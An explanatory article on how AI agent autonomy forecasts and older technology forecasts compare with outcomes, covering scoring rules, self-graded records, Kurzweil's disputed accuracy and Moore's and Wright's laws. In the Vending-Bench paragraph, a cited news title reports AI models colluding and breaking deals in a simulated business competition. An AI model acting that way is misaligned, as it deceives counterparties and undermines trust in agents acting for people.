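# How well forecasts of AI agent autonomy have matched what happened

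## What these forecasts predict and how they are scored

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment card. Its autonomy is the amount of work it completes without a human making decisions for it, correcting it or rescuing it. Since the 1960s, people have predicted when machines would work without human help. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so anyone can compare those timeline forecasts (statements of when an event will happen) with what happened.

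Two people who agree on what an agent did can still disagree about whether a forecast came true, because they took it to predict different events or because one of them gives credit for a near miss.

### Four milestones

A hypothetical forecast from 2024, "By August 2026, AI agents will order the stock for shops," could refer to any of four events, which may happen years apart.

- An agent completes a test task: it orders stock in a simulation.
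- An agent completes real work: it orders stock for an actual shop, with actual money.
- An agent operates for months without intervention, meaning that no human steps in to correct, rescue or overrule it.
- Shops in general adopt agents for the job.

The forecast was right about the test task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages inventory, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and must handle failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, three leading AI models ran rival machines on the same simulated street, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*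 (2026). Much of the best-known evidence on AI progress also concerns test tasks, including time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

The forecast also holds for real work, as long as it doesn't require orders that a competent manager would place. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna chooses the products and the prices, but it also bought too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they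 named the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

The forecast looks wrong about months of operation without intervention. The café's staff had to tell the agent that eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven it suggested. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna, about four months into operating in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but first needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written. Other cases are harder to classify. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs wrote that the agents running its seven office vending machines made all the business decisions, but that its staff might help with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked. A forecaster needs to decide beforehand whether help that an agent requests and pays for counts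 as an intervention.

Measured adoption depends almost entirely on what counts as adoption. TechRadar's *Over two-thirds of retailers have already partially deployed AI agents for efficiency* cites a survey by Fluent Commerce, a software vendor, in which 70% of retailers were piloting agents or had partly introduced them, but only 8% had fully deployed AI across their operations. A survey by NVIDIA found that 47% of respondents in retail and consumer goods were using or assessing agents, and 20% already had agents active. Both companies have a commercial interest in adoption, so their figures are more likely to be too high than too low. Using agents to order stock was still largely a plan, with 30% of the retailers in a survey covered by eCommerceNews expecting to deploy them in inventory management. By these figures, a forecast that most retailers would be trying agents would be correct,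 but a forecast that most would have handed stock ordering over to them would be wrong.

Some forecasters do name a threshold. The State of AI Report is an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the next twelve months. In 2025, it predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made through AI agents, and that spending on advertising aimed at such agents would reach $5 billion. The report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which also lists the verdicts on all earlier forecasts, marks this one as a miss because neither figure could be established.

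### From a sentence to a score

Scoring a forecast starts with resolving it, which means deciding whether and when the event happened, using a rule fixed in advance. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a forecaster considers the following event: an AI agent places every stock order for one real shop for six months, and no human changes or cancels any of them. The forecast is resolved by checking the shop's order log. Suppose also that the event first happens at the very end of 2028.

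She could state a deadline, "by the end of 2027", with or without a probability. She could give a median date, the date by which she thinks the event is exactly as likely as not to have happened. Or she could give a full distribution, with a probability for every date:

| By the end of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the event has happened | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

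The distribution contains the simpler forms. Her median date is the end of 2026, and her probability for the 2027 deadline is 70%. Six common scores then give six rather different impressions of the same forecaster:

| Score | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | Did the event happen by the deadline? | End of 2028 against end of 2027 | Miss |
| Error in years | Actual date − median date | 2028 − 2026 | 2 years |
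| Error as a share of lead time | Error ÷ (median date − date of the forecast) | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |
| Brier score | (p − y)² | (0.7 − 0)² | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic score | −ln(probability of the actual outcome) | −ln(0.3) | 1.20 |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{T ≤ x})² dx | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.01 | 0.85 years |

Scoring forecasts as hit or miss is the easiest method to understand, but it loses the most information, because a forecast that comes true three years late gets the same mark as one that never comes true. The State of AI Report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That counted as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

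Error in years shows how far off a forecast was and in which direction, with a positive number meaning that the event came later than the forecaster expected. Dividing the error by lead time, the time between making the forecast and the date it names, puts short and long forecasts on one scale, since a two-year error is large for a three-year forecast but small for a twenty-year one. On this scale, an event can be late by any amount but early by at most 100% of the lead time, because it can't happen before the forecast is made. This skews averages towards lateness, so a median is safer.

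The last three scores in the table grade probabilities. In the Brier score, p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so the invented forecaster did worse on this question than if she had said 50%. The logarithmic score is calculated from the probability she gave to what happened, here the 30% she left for "not by the end of 2027". Lower is again better, and saying 50% would have scored 0.69. The two scores differ most at the extremes. If she had said 99%, her Brier score would have been 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while her logarithmic score would have risen to 4.6. If she had said 100%, her logarithmic score would have been infinite.

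Why square the error, when the plain difference between p and y would be simpler? The reason is honesty. Suppose she truly believes the chance is q but states p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. She does best, by her own lights, by stating what she believes. With the plain difference, a forecaster who believes 70% minimises her expected penalty by claiming 100%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS are all strictly proper, meaning that honesty is the only best strategy. That doesn't make them interchangeable. As Waghmare and Ziegel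 point out, different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Readers of older papers should also check the sign: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set up their scores so that higher is better.

The CRPS extends the Brier score to dates. F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by date x, T is the date it happened, and 1{T ≤ x} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The score is the squared gap between F(x) and 1{T ≤ x}, added up over time. If her probabilities change only at year ends and the event happens at the end of 2028, her 10% during 2025 adds 0.01 to the score, her 30% during 2026 adds 0.09, her 50% during 2027 adds 0.25, and her 70% during 2028 adds 0.49. After the event 1{T ≤ x} is 1, so her remaining 10% doubt during 2029 adds a final 0.01.

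The total, 0.85, is in years, so it can be compared with an ordinary error. When a forecast names a single date with no uncertainty, its CRPS equals the absolute error, as *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) notes. If the forecaster had said only "the end of 2026", she would have scored 2 years. Spreading her probability over several years cut the penalty by more than half.

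A scenario is harder to score because it describes a long sequence of events with stated or implied dates, and the whole sequence almost never comes true exactly. Ten independent events that each have an 80% chance of happening have an 11% chance of all happening. Graders therefore break a scenario into separate claims. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does this for the organisation's own scenario and calculates a pace multiplier, which is the ratio of the actual speed of progress to the predicted speed.

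None of these numbers means much for a single forecast. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events that someone gives a 30% chance should happen. Forecasters can get a decent average score even if they tend to overestimate or underestimate how likely events are. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon looked at 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 expected if their probabilities were perfectly calibrated. But the median predictions implied that about 17 of the developments would happen on time, and 11 did. Dillon considered this weak evidence that the users expected too much, because the questions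 weren't independent.

People also disagree about how good a given score is. Metaculus's own review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, rejected a description of its yes-or-no forecasts as "near chance". Those forecasts scored 0.207, modestly better than the 0.25 of a coin flip.

### How a record gets distorted

The State of AI Report has one of the longer public records in the field and publishes a reason for every verdict, so it is a good place to see how much the marking matters. Of the 69 forecasts that its authors made from 2018 to 2025 and have since graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. Counting full hits only,

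33 ÷ 69 = 48%.

The report also gives each partial half a point:

(33 + 0.5 × 13) ÷ 69 = 39.5 ÷ 69 = 57%.

Giving partials half credit therefore adds nine percentage points to the score. Counting them as full hits would raise it to 67%. Half credit made the most difference in the latest batch, the ten forecasts from 2025, which produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. That batch scores 20% on full hits alone and 45% with half credit. Three of the ten forecasts concerned AI agents, and none was a hit. The one about retail sales missed, while those about agents making a scientific discovery and about an agent-driven cyberattack reaching the UN or NATO were partials.

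The State of AI Report defines a partial as a forecast that was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or who caused it. This is reasonable to record, but someone deciding whether to hand a shop's ordering to an agent may care about exactly the condition that failed.

The forecasters grade themselves, and they advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion, but some of the hits are doubtful too. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with ten times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model that earned the hit scored lower, at 89.53% against 90.88%, and had only about five times fewer parameters, at 475 million against 2.44 billion. A 2023 forecast about a large AI company and a specialised chip maker became a hit after the next year's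 report broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the stated policy is that the original wording never changes. A forecast that a company would face an investigation over the 2024 US election received a partial with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." Counting all three as misses would lower the strict rate from 48% to 45%, and the rate with half credit for partials from 57% to 54%. These lenient grades therefore add about three percentage points to either rate, compared with the nine points added by giving partials half credit.

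Vague wording leaves the grader nothing firm to check. One forecast in the 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027", without saying which of the many competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) it means. An early prediction that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion" got a partial, along with the admission that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Even careful authors run into this problem. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a forecast that AI would write, from scratch, a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. By the middle of 2026, agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several mathematically minded readers doubted that agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper. The author called the prediction ambiguous and thought it "beaten in spirit", though a stricter grader would have waited until AI had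 written such a paper.

Which forecasts people remember also affects how accurate a forecaster seems. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven forecasts, ten of them hits and one partially correct. A reader who knew only those would put the strict hit rate at 91%. The page also gives the full record, unlike most collections of famous predictions. Critics can create the opposite impression by quoting only the 23 misses.

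Even a full list of hits and misses can't show skill by itself, because some forecasts are easy to get right. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its forecasts name unusual events. This is mostly fair, but at least four of its 33 hits were predictions that little would change, such as "limited progress" on global AI governance. Without a stated probability for each forecast, nobody can calculate a Brier score, check calibration, or tell whether a forecaster who is right half the time is bold or timid.

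### Forecasts whose dates have not come

Scoring only the events that have already happened can make accurate forecasts look far too cautious. Suppose 100 forecasts each give a different event a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and those probabilities are exactly right, with a 5% chance falling in each year. After two years, about ten of the events will have happened, and the other 90 will have no outcome yet because their deadlines are eight years away. Someone who scores only the resolved forecasts will see that all ten events happened, though each was given only a 50% chance, and that the median dates look at least eight years too late.

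Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested this with a simulation of 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Events seemed to happen more often than this forecaster had predicted at every check until the last deadline had passed, when the gap disappeared. Lehmann then examined 2,018 events that had resolved on Metaculus as of August 2024. Including the 35 whose deadlines were still in the future raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. The share of resolved events with future deadlines can be much higher for AI milestones, since so many of those forecasts run for decades.

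Dillon found this pattern in the date questions about AI on Metaculus. Of 41 such questions, 7 had resolved, and 6 of the 7 events had come earlier than the median forecast. It would be easy to conclude that forecasters underestimate AI. But looking at all 41 questions points the other way, if weakly:

| Chance that forecasters gave the event of happening by the time of the check | Questions | Events that happened |
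|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

For the eleven questions in the first three rows, even the lowest probability in each band implies nearly six events, but four happened. The sample is small, and Dillon noted that one more event in the top row perhaps should have counted. Slow resolution also adds noise. The person responsible for many of the site's AI questions had told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later this hadn't happened.

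The same problem affects tests of AI systems as forecasters, where researchers ask a model about past events as if they were still in the future. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare it to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

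The remedy is to choose forecasts by their deadlines and never by their outcomes. Paleka and colleagues would keep a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of scoring, and Lehmann likewise discards early successes whose deadlines haven't passed. For median dates, a simple check is whether about half of the events had happened by their median dates, counting every forecast whose date has passed, including those for events that still haven't happened. If a forecast named 2020 and the event hadn't happened by 2026, the error is at least six years. Leaving that forecast out because the final error is unknown would make the forecaster look more accurate.

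Lehmann prefers full distributions because they largely avoid the wait. At the end of 2026, the invented forecaster's shop has not yet run for six months without a correction, and nobody knows when one will. But her forecasts of 10% for 2024, 30% for 2025 and 50% for 2026 can already be scored, and their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25.

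## Long-range technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 2000s

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of long-range speculation from the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The list is easier to score than most old predictions because all hundred items share a deadline that has passed.

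### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 45% of the forecasts it examined came true in time. Eight experts from a range of scientific fields graded each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, satellite broadcasts to homes and "pervasive business use of computers". The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the better results in computing and communication to a trend that was easy to see in 1967, when equipment in both fields had been getting steadily cheaper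 and more capable. That is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI agents, but the forecast about business computers was easy to meet. It required only that businesses use computers widely, and didn't specify how much work the computers would do without people.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, took the panel's grades as given and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This might mean only that they thought most of the hundred were fairly likely. But the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener considered even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or odds from 1:5 to 5:1 (17% to 83%). Muehlhauser reasons that if the items on this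 second list were less likely than those on the first, every item on the first must have had a probability above 83%.

On that reading the forecasts were badly overconfident. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. At 83% the score would still have been 0.39. Muehlhauser is more cautious about whether 45% was a poor hit rate, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred innovations. Some of the wording was also loose enough for the panel to disagree about what had happened. "New techniques for keeping physically fit" is hard to grade in any year.

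### What larger samples found

A single book may be unusually accurate or inaccurate, so other researchers have pooled forecasts from many documents. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) drew on a project that analysed 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended that work to forecasts of ten years or more about technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and established the outcomes of 435.

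Both studies counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. For example, if a forecast made in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded forecasts by a much more lenient rule. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. A technology earned full marks if, anywhere in the world, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The graders could give partial credit.

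| Study | Forecasts graded | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Average panel grade of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of lead time | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | Within 30% of lead time | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Working system exists by the deadline | Mean score of 0.76 out of 1 |

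The range from 14% to 76% reflects differences between the tests at least as much as differences between the forecasters. Kott and Perconti gave full marks when a technology arrived twenty years early, which the 30% rule would have counted as a miss. They also removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", and some of their statements predicted that a technology would *not* be available. Most of their graders gave full marks to the forecasts that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned and that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Those marks show only that the technology reached the first of the four milestones, completing a test task, or at best early real work. The scouting forecast could have earned full marks even if no army ever relied on robots for scouting.

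Despite the change of rules, Kott and Perconti found much the same split as Albright. Forecasts about sensing, computing and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

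### Trends, experts and lead times

Mullins sorted forecasts by forecasting method. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and a few forecasts she excluded as outliers. A negative average error means events came earlier than predicted.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened within the 30% window | Happened at all | Average error, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | +0.6 years |
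| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | −0.4 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | −1.4 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | −0.8 years |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% | −6.3 years |

Quantitative trend analysis was more accurate than expert judgement, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Any advantage it had over models or qualitative trends could be due to chance. Fye and colleagues likewise found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones.

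This evidence for trends is weaker than it seems. Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample came from a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Some of its predictions were so unclear that they seemed to describe things that already existed. One was that soldiers would carry a light rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents, including a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, so the quantitative forecasts may have done better partly because some of what they covered was easier to predict.

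The two studies also disagree about what experts predict well. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, and concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will occur while quantitative methods are best at predicting *when*. In Mullins's sample, experts came last on both. Because so much of that sample comes from one report, the result is a reason to doubt Fye and colleagues' conclusion but only weak evidence for the opposite.

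Mullins also claims that every method did better than random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time under her assumptions. The claim doesn't follow for expert judgement, because her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing. Experts scored 17%, which was too close to 21% for the test to show that they did worse, but that isn't evidence that they did better.

Fye and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones. Mullins found almost no decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. She had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so her result is compatible with short forecasts doing better. But 37% of her long-range technology forecasts succeeded under the same rule, far more than the 14% Fye and colleagues found. The results evidently depend a great deal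 on which documents a study samples.

The flat success rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the 30% window grows with the lead time. A ten-year forecast can be three years off and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can be nine years off, a difference that matters to anyone planning around the date.

### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The best-known claim of accuracy in this field comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who later became a director of engineering at Google. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his own predictions from the 1990s about 2009. He judged 115 of 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, according to *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a post by another professional forecaster. Adding the first two groups gives

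(115 + 12) ÷ 147 = 86%.

AI for Good, a United Nations platform, has since quoted Kurzweil as saying that 86% of the predictions were correct "to the year". By his own count, at most 78% were, because the 86% included predictions he had graded "essentially correct", a group that covered those off by a year or two. Forecasters who grade themselves often give high marks. The post's author had also graded his own team's forecasts and put 88% of them in the top two groups.

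In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu judged only 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. He graded a different set, taken from a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86%, and most of its items were about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteer graders also found the 2019 predictions considerably less accurate than the ones for 2009. The two percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, but Luu's reasons for individual verdicts show how much of the remaining gap comes from reading the predictions strictly.

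- **Small computers.** Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books". Luu marked this wrong, since only the books had come true. A grader who split the sentence into four predictions would have found one hit, and one who cared about the direction might have given credit for the whole.
- **Neural networks.** Kurzweil expected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" to be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but Luu marked it wrong because of the "and". A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* took almost the opposite view, that people in 1999 would have dismissed the prediction and that it deserved credit even with the genetic algorithms wrong.
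- **Cochlear implants.** Luu accepted the prediction that these hearing devices would be widely used by 2019, but thought it trivial because it was arguably true already in 1999. The volunteers couldn't agree. Their most common grade was "true", yet many chose "false" or "weakly false", probably because they had different ideas of what "widely used" meant.

Luu also excluded some predictions from the total. One was that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009, which he called technically true but too poorly defined to mean anything. Counting it as a hit would have raised Kurzweil's score slightly.

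The prediction closest to AI-run business was that by 2019 the vast majority of business interactions would involve a "simulated retailer" dealing with either a human or a human's virtual assistant. Luu tentatively judged this wrong, with the verdict depending on what counts as a simulated retailer. Under any demanding definition, the prediction was far too early.

How much would a different grader change the result? In the volunteer exercise, 34 people graded 105 predictions for 2019. Of all the grades they gave, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Luu objected that these percentages pool individual grades, although volunteers had skipped different questions, and so don't show what share of the *predictions* came true. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepted most of that point and recounted the predictions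 without the nine graders who had skipped the most:

| A prediction counts as true if | True, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| its average grade is below 1.5 (1 is "true", 5 is "false") | 3 |
| its median grade is "true" | 6 |
| its average grade is below 2 | 8 |
| its most common grade is "true" | 14 |

Kurzweil's score for 2019 ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on the scoring rule. Even the highest score is far below 86%.

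### The dispute over whether the record is "fine"

Luu's article was partly a response to *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to examine predictions in the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so their reputations hadn't depended on their predictions being right. Arb rated each prediction for accuracy and for difficulty, which ranged from things already generally known to things that no existing trend suggested.

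Karnofsky examined predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead and found that Asimov and Clarke had got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. He was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions tended to be detailed and far from obvious. Heinlein's correct predictions included an easy one, that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky concluded that the three were collectively "mediocre" but not hopeless, and that modern forecasters who weigh evidence and state probabilities should do better. He admitted that there was no clear benchmark for a "fine" track record.

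Luu gave the futurists he could score much lower marks, including 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. He thought Karnofsky had repeatedly graded too generously. Karnofsky's percentages left out near misses along with ambiguous cases, whereas Luu would have counted near misses as misses. Luu also thought some of the supposed hits weren't predictions. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, and another said only that something "may well" happen. He conceded, though, that even after stricter grading the three writers did significantly better than his futurists.

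Some of the disagreement is therefore about who was in the sample. The rest is about how to grade a forecast. Luu grades predictions exactly as written, so the date and every part of a prediction joined by "and" must be correct, and doesn't grade claims that something may happen. Karnofsky gives more weight to whether a prediction was hard to make and turned out roughly right, and deliberately ignores how confident the forecasters were.

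Both accept that a hit rate means little without some idea of how difficult the predictions were. Luu's best example is the economist Bryan Caplan, who reported winning all 23 of his bets, largely by betting against other people's extravagant claims. That method will almost never identify a big change in advance. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on more ambitious predictions about software. Luu credits Yegge's deep knowledge of the subject, but Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead, and Luu had chosen him from memory as someone with a good record.

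Luu's standard is more useful than Karnofsky's to a shop owner deciding when to hand stock ordering to an agent, because a forecast that comes true five years late would have led to a bad purchase. Karnofsky was asking whether predictions about advanced AI deserve any attention, and a 50% hit rate on difficult questions would be more than enough for that. A common objection to hit-or-miss scoring, raised in the LessWrong reply, is that Luu's strict count treats an event that comes a year late like one that never comes.

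### Too early or too late

Amara's law, a popular saying, holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Applied to dates, it implies that predicted years will be too early in short-range forecasts and too late in long-range ones.

The large samples give little support to this saying. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Mullins found the same for forecasts of ten years or more. When predicted events happened, they came on average about one year sooner than forecast, and the errors showed no clear pattern as lead times grew. The only slight sign of a trend came from twelve outliers that missed by more than 23 years, and it contradicted the saying, since events tended to fall further behind the forecast as lead times grew.

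That balance also depends on leaving out everything that hadn't happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, about 187 had no date of occurrence, so their error in years couldn't be calculated. Some of these described a state of affairs, such as a level of economic growth, that may never arise. The others gave dates that were too early, and including them would push the average in that direction, even at lead times of several decades. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts also tended to be too early, with more than half of the innovations on their list still missing after 33 years. Kurzweil's did too. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and by 2016, as Luu notes, he had moved the date to 2029.

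The saying could still be right about technologies that nobody predicted. All these studies start from predictions, so these technologies can't count against the forecasters. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, since an army can lose as much by failing to foresee a weapon as by expecting one that never arrives.

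## Extrapolating steady trends in cost and performance

Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best in Mullins's sample, but some of them were about population. Technology costs are a harder test. Researchers have collected yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and calculated how wrong a forecaster would have been by assuming that past rates of improvement would continue.

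### Doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double whatever its size. If its doubling time is d years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). A doubling time of two years therefore means growth of 41% a year, or 32-fold growth in a decade. Turning the formula round gives the time needed to grow by a factor F:

t = d × log₂ F.

Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, or 20 years if each takes two years and 10 if each takes one. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so if the estimated doubling time is 25% too short, the estimated wait is too. An error in F, the growth required, matters less. If the forecaster needs twice as much growth as she thought, the date becomes one doubling time later, however distant it was. The same arithmetic works for falling costs, with halving times in place of doubling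 times.

A modest change in doubling time makes a large difference over a decade. For about half a century, the number of computations a computer could perform per joule of energy doubled roughly every 1.57 years, a trend named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, which cut the gain over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

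In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noted that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for at least ten years, which implied about thousandfold growth, and the prediction roughly held. In 1975 he revised the rate for the following decade to a doubling every two years. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the economics of reading DNA, calls that forecast accurate. The trend continued for decades longer than Moore had predicted.

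Doubling every year from 1975 to 1985 would have meant 1,024-fold growth, while the revised rate of doubling every two years meant 32-fold growth. Extending the successful 1965 forecast by another ten years would have given a figure 32 times too high.

Moore's law also influenced the trend it described, because chip companies used it to plan their research and development. The law was partly a target, which may have made the trend steadier than those that no industry plans around.

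Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, rose alongside the number of transistors for decades. Smaller transistors could switch faster, and each used less power, so a chip packed with more of them didn't get hotter. Around 2005, clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second because faster chips would have overheated, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. A forecast from 2000 that transistor counts would keep doubling came true, but one that clock speeds would keep rising failed within about five years.

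### Wright's law

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = B × e^(−rt),

where B is a constant and r is the rate of improvement. Wright's law instead ties cost to experience. Theodore Wright studied the cost of aircraft in 1936 and explained that labour became cheaper as workers gained experience with the manufacturing process. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, and later researchers extended the idea to technologies whose designs change. In its general form the law is

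cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is the total number of units ever produced and w measures how fast producers learn. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper.

Under Moore's law, cost falls over time whatever people do, whereas under Wright's law it stops falling if production stops. But the two laws are hard to tell apart when total production, x, grows exponentially. If x = A × e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A) ÷ g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives a cost proportional to x^(−r/g), which is Wright's law with w = r/g. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every technology it examined, and that the measured values of w were close to r/g.

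If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of decline as before. Wright's law can't give a date by itself, because the forecaster first has to predict future production.

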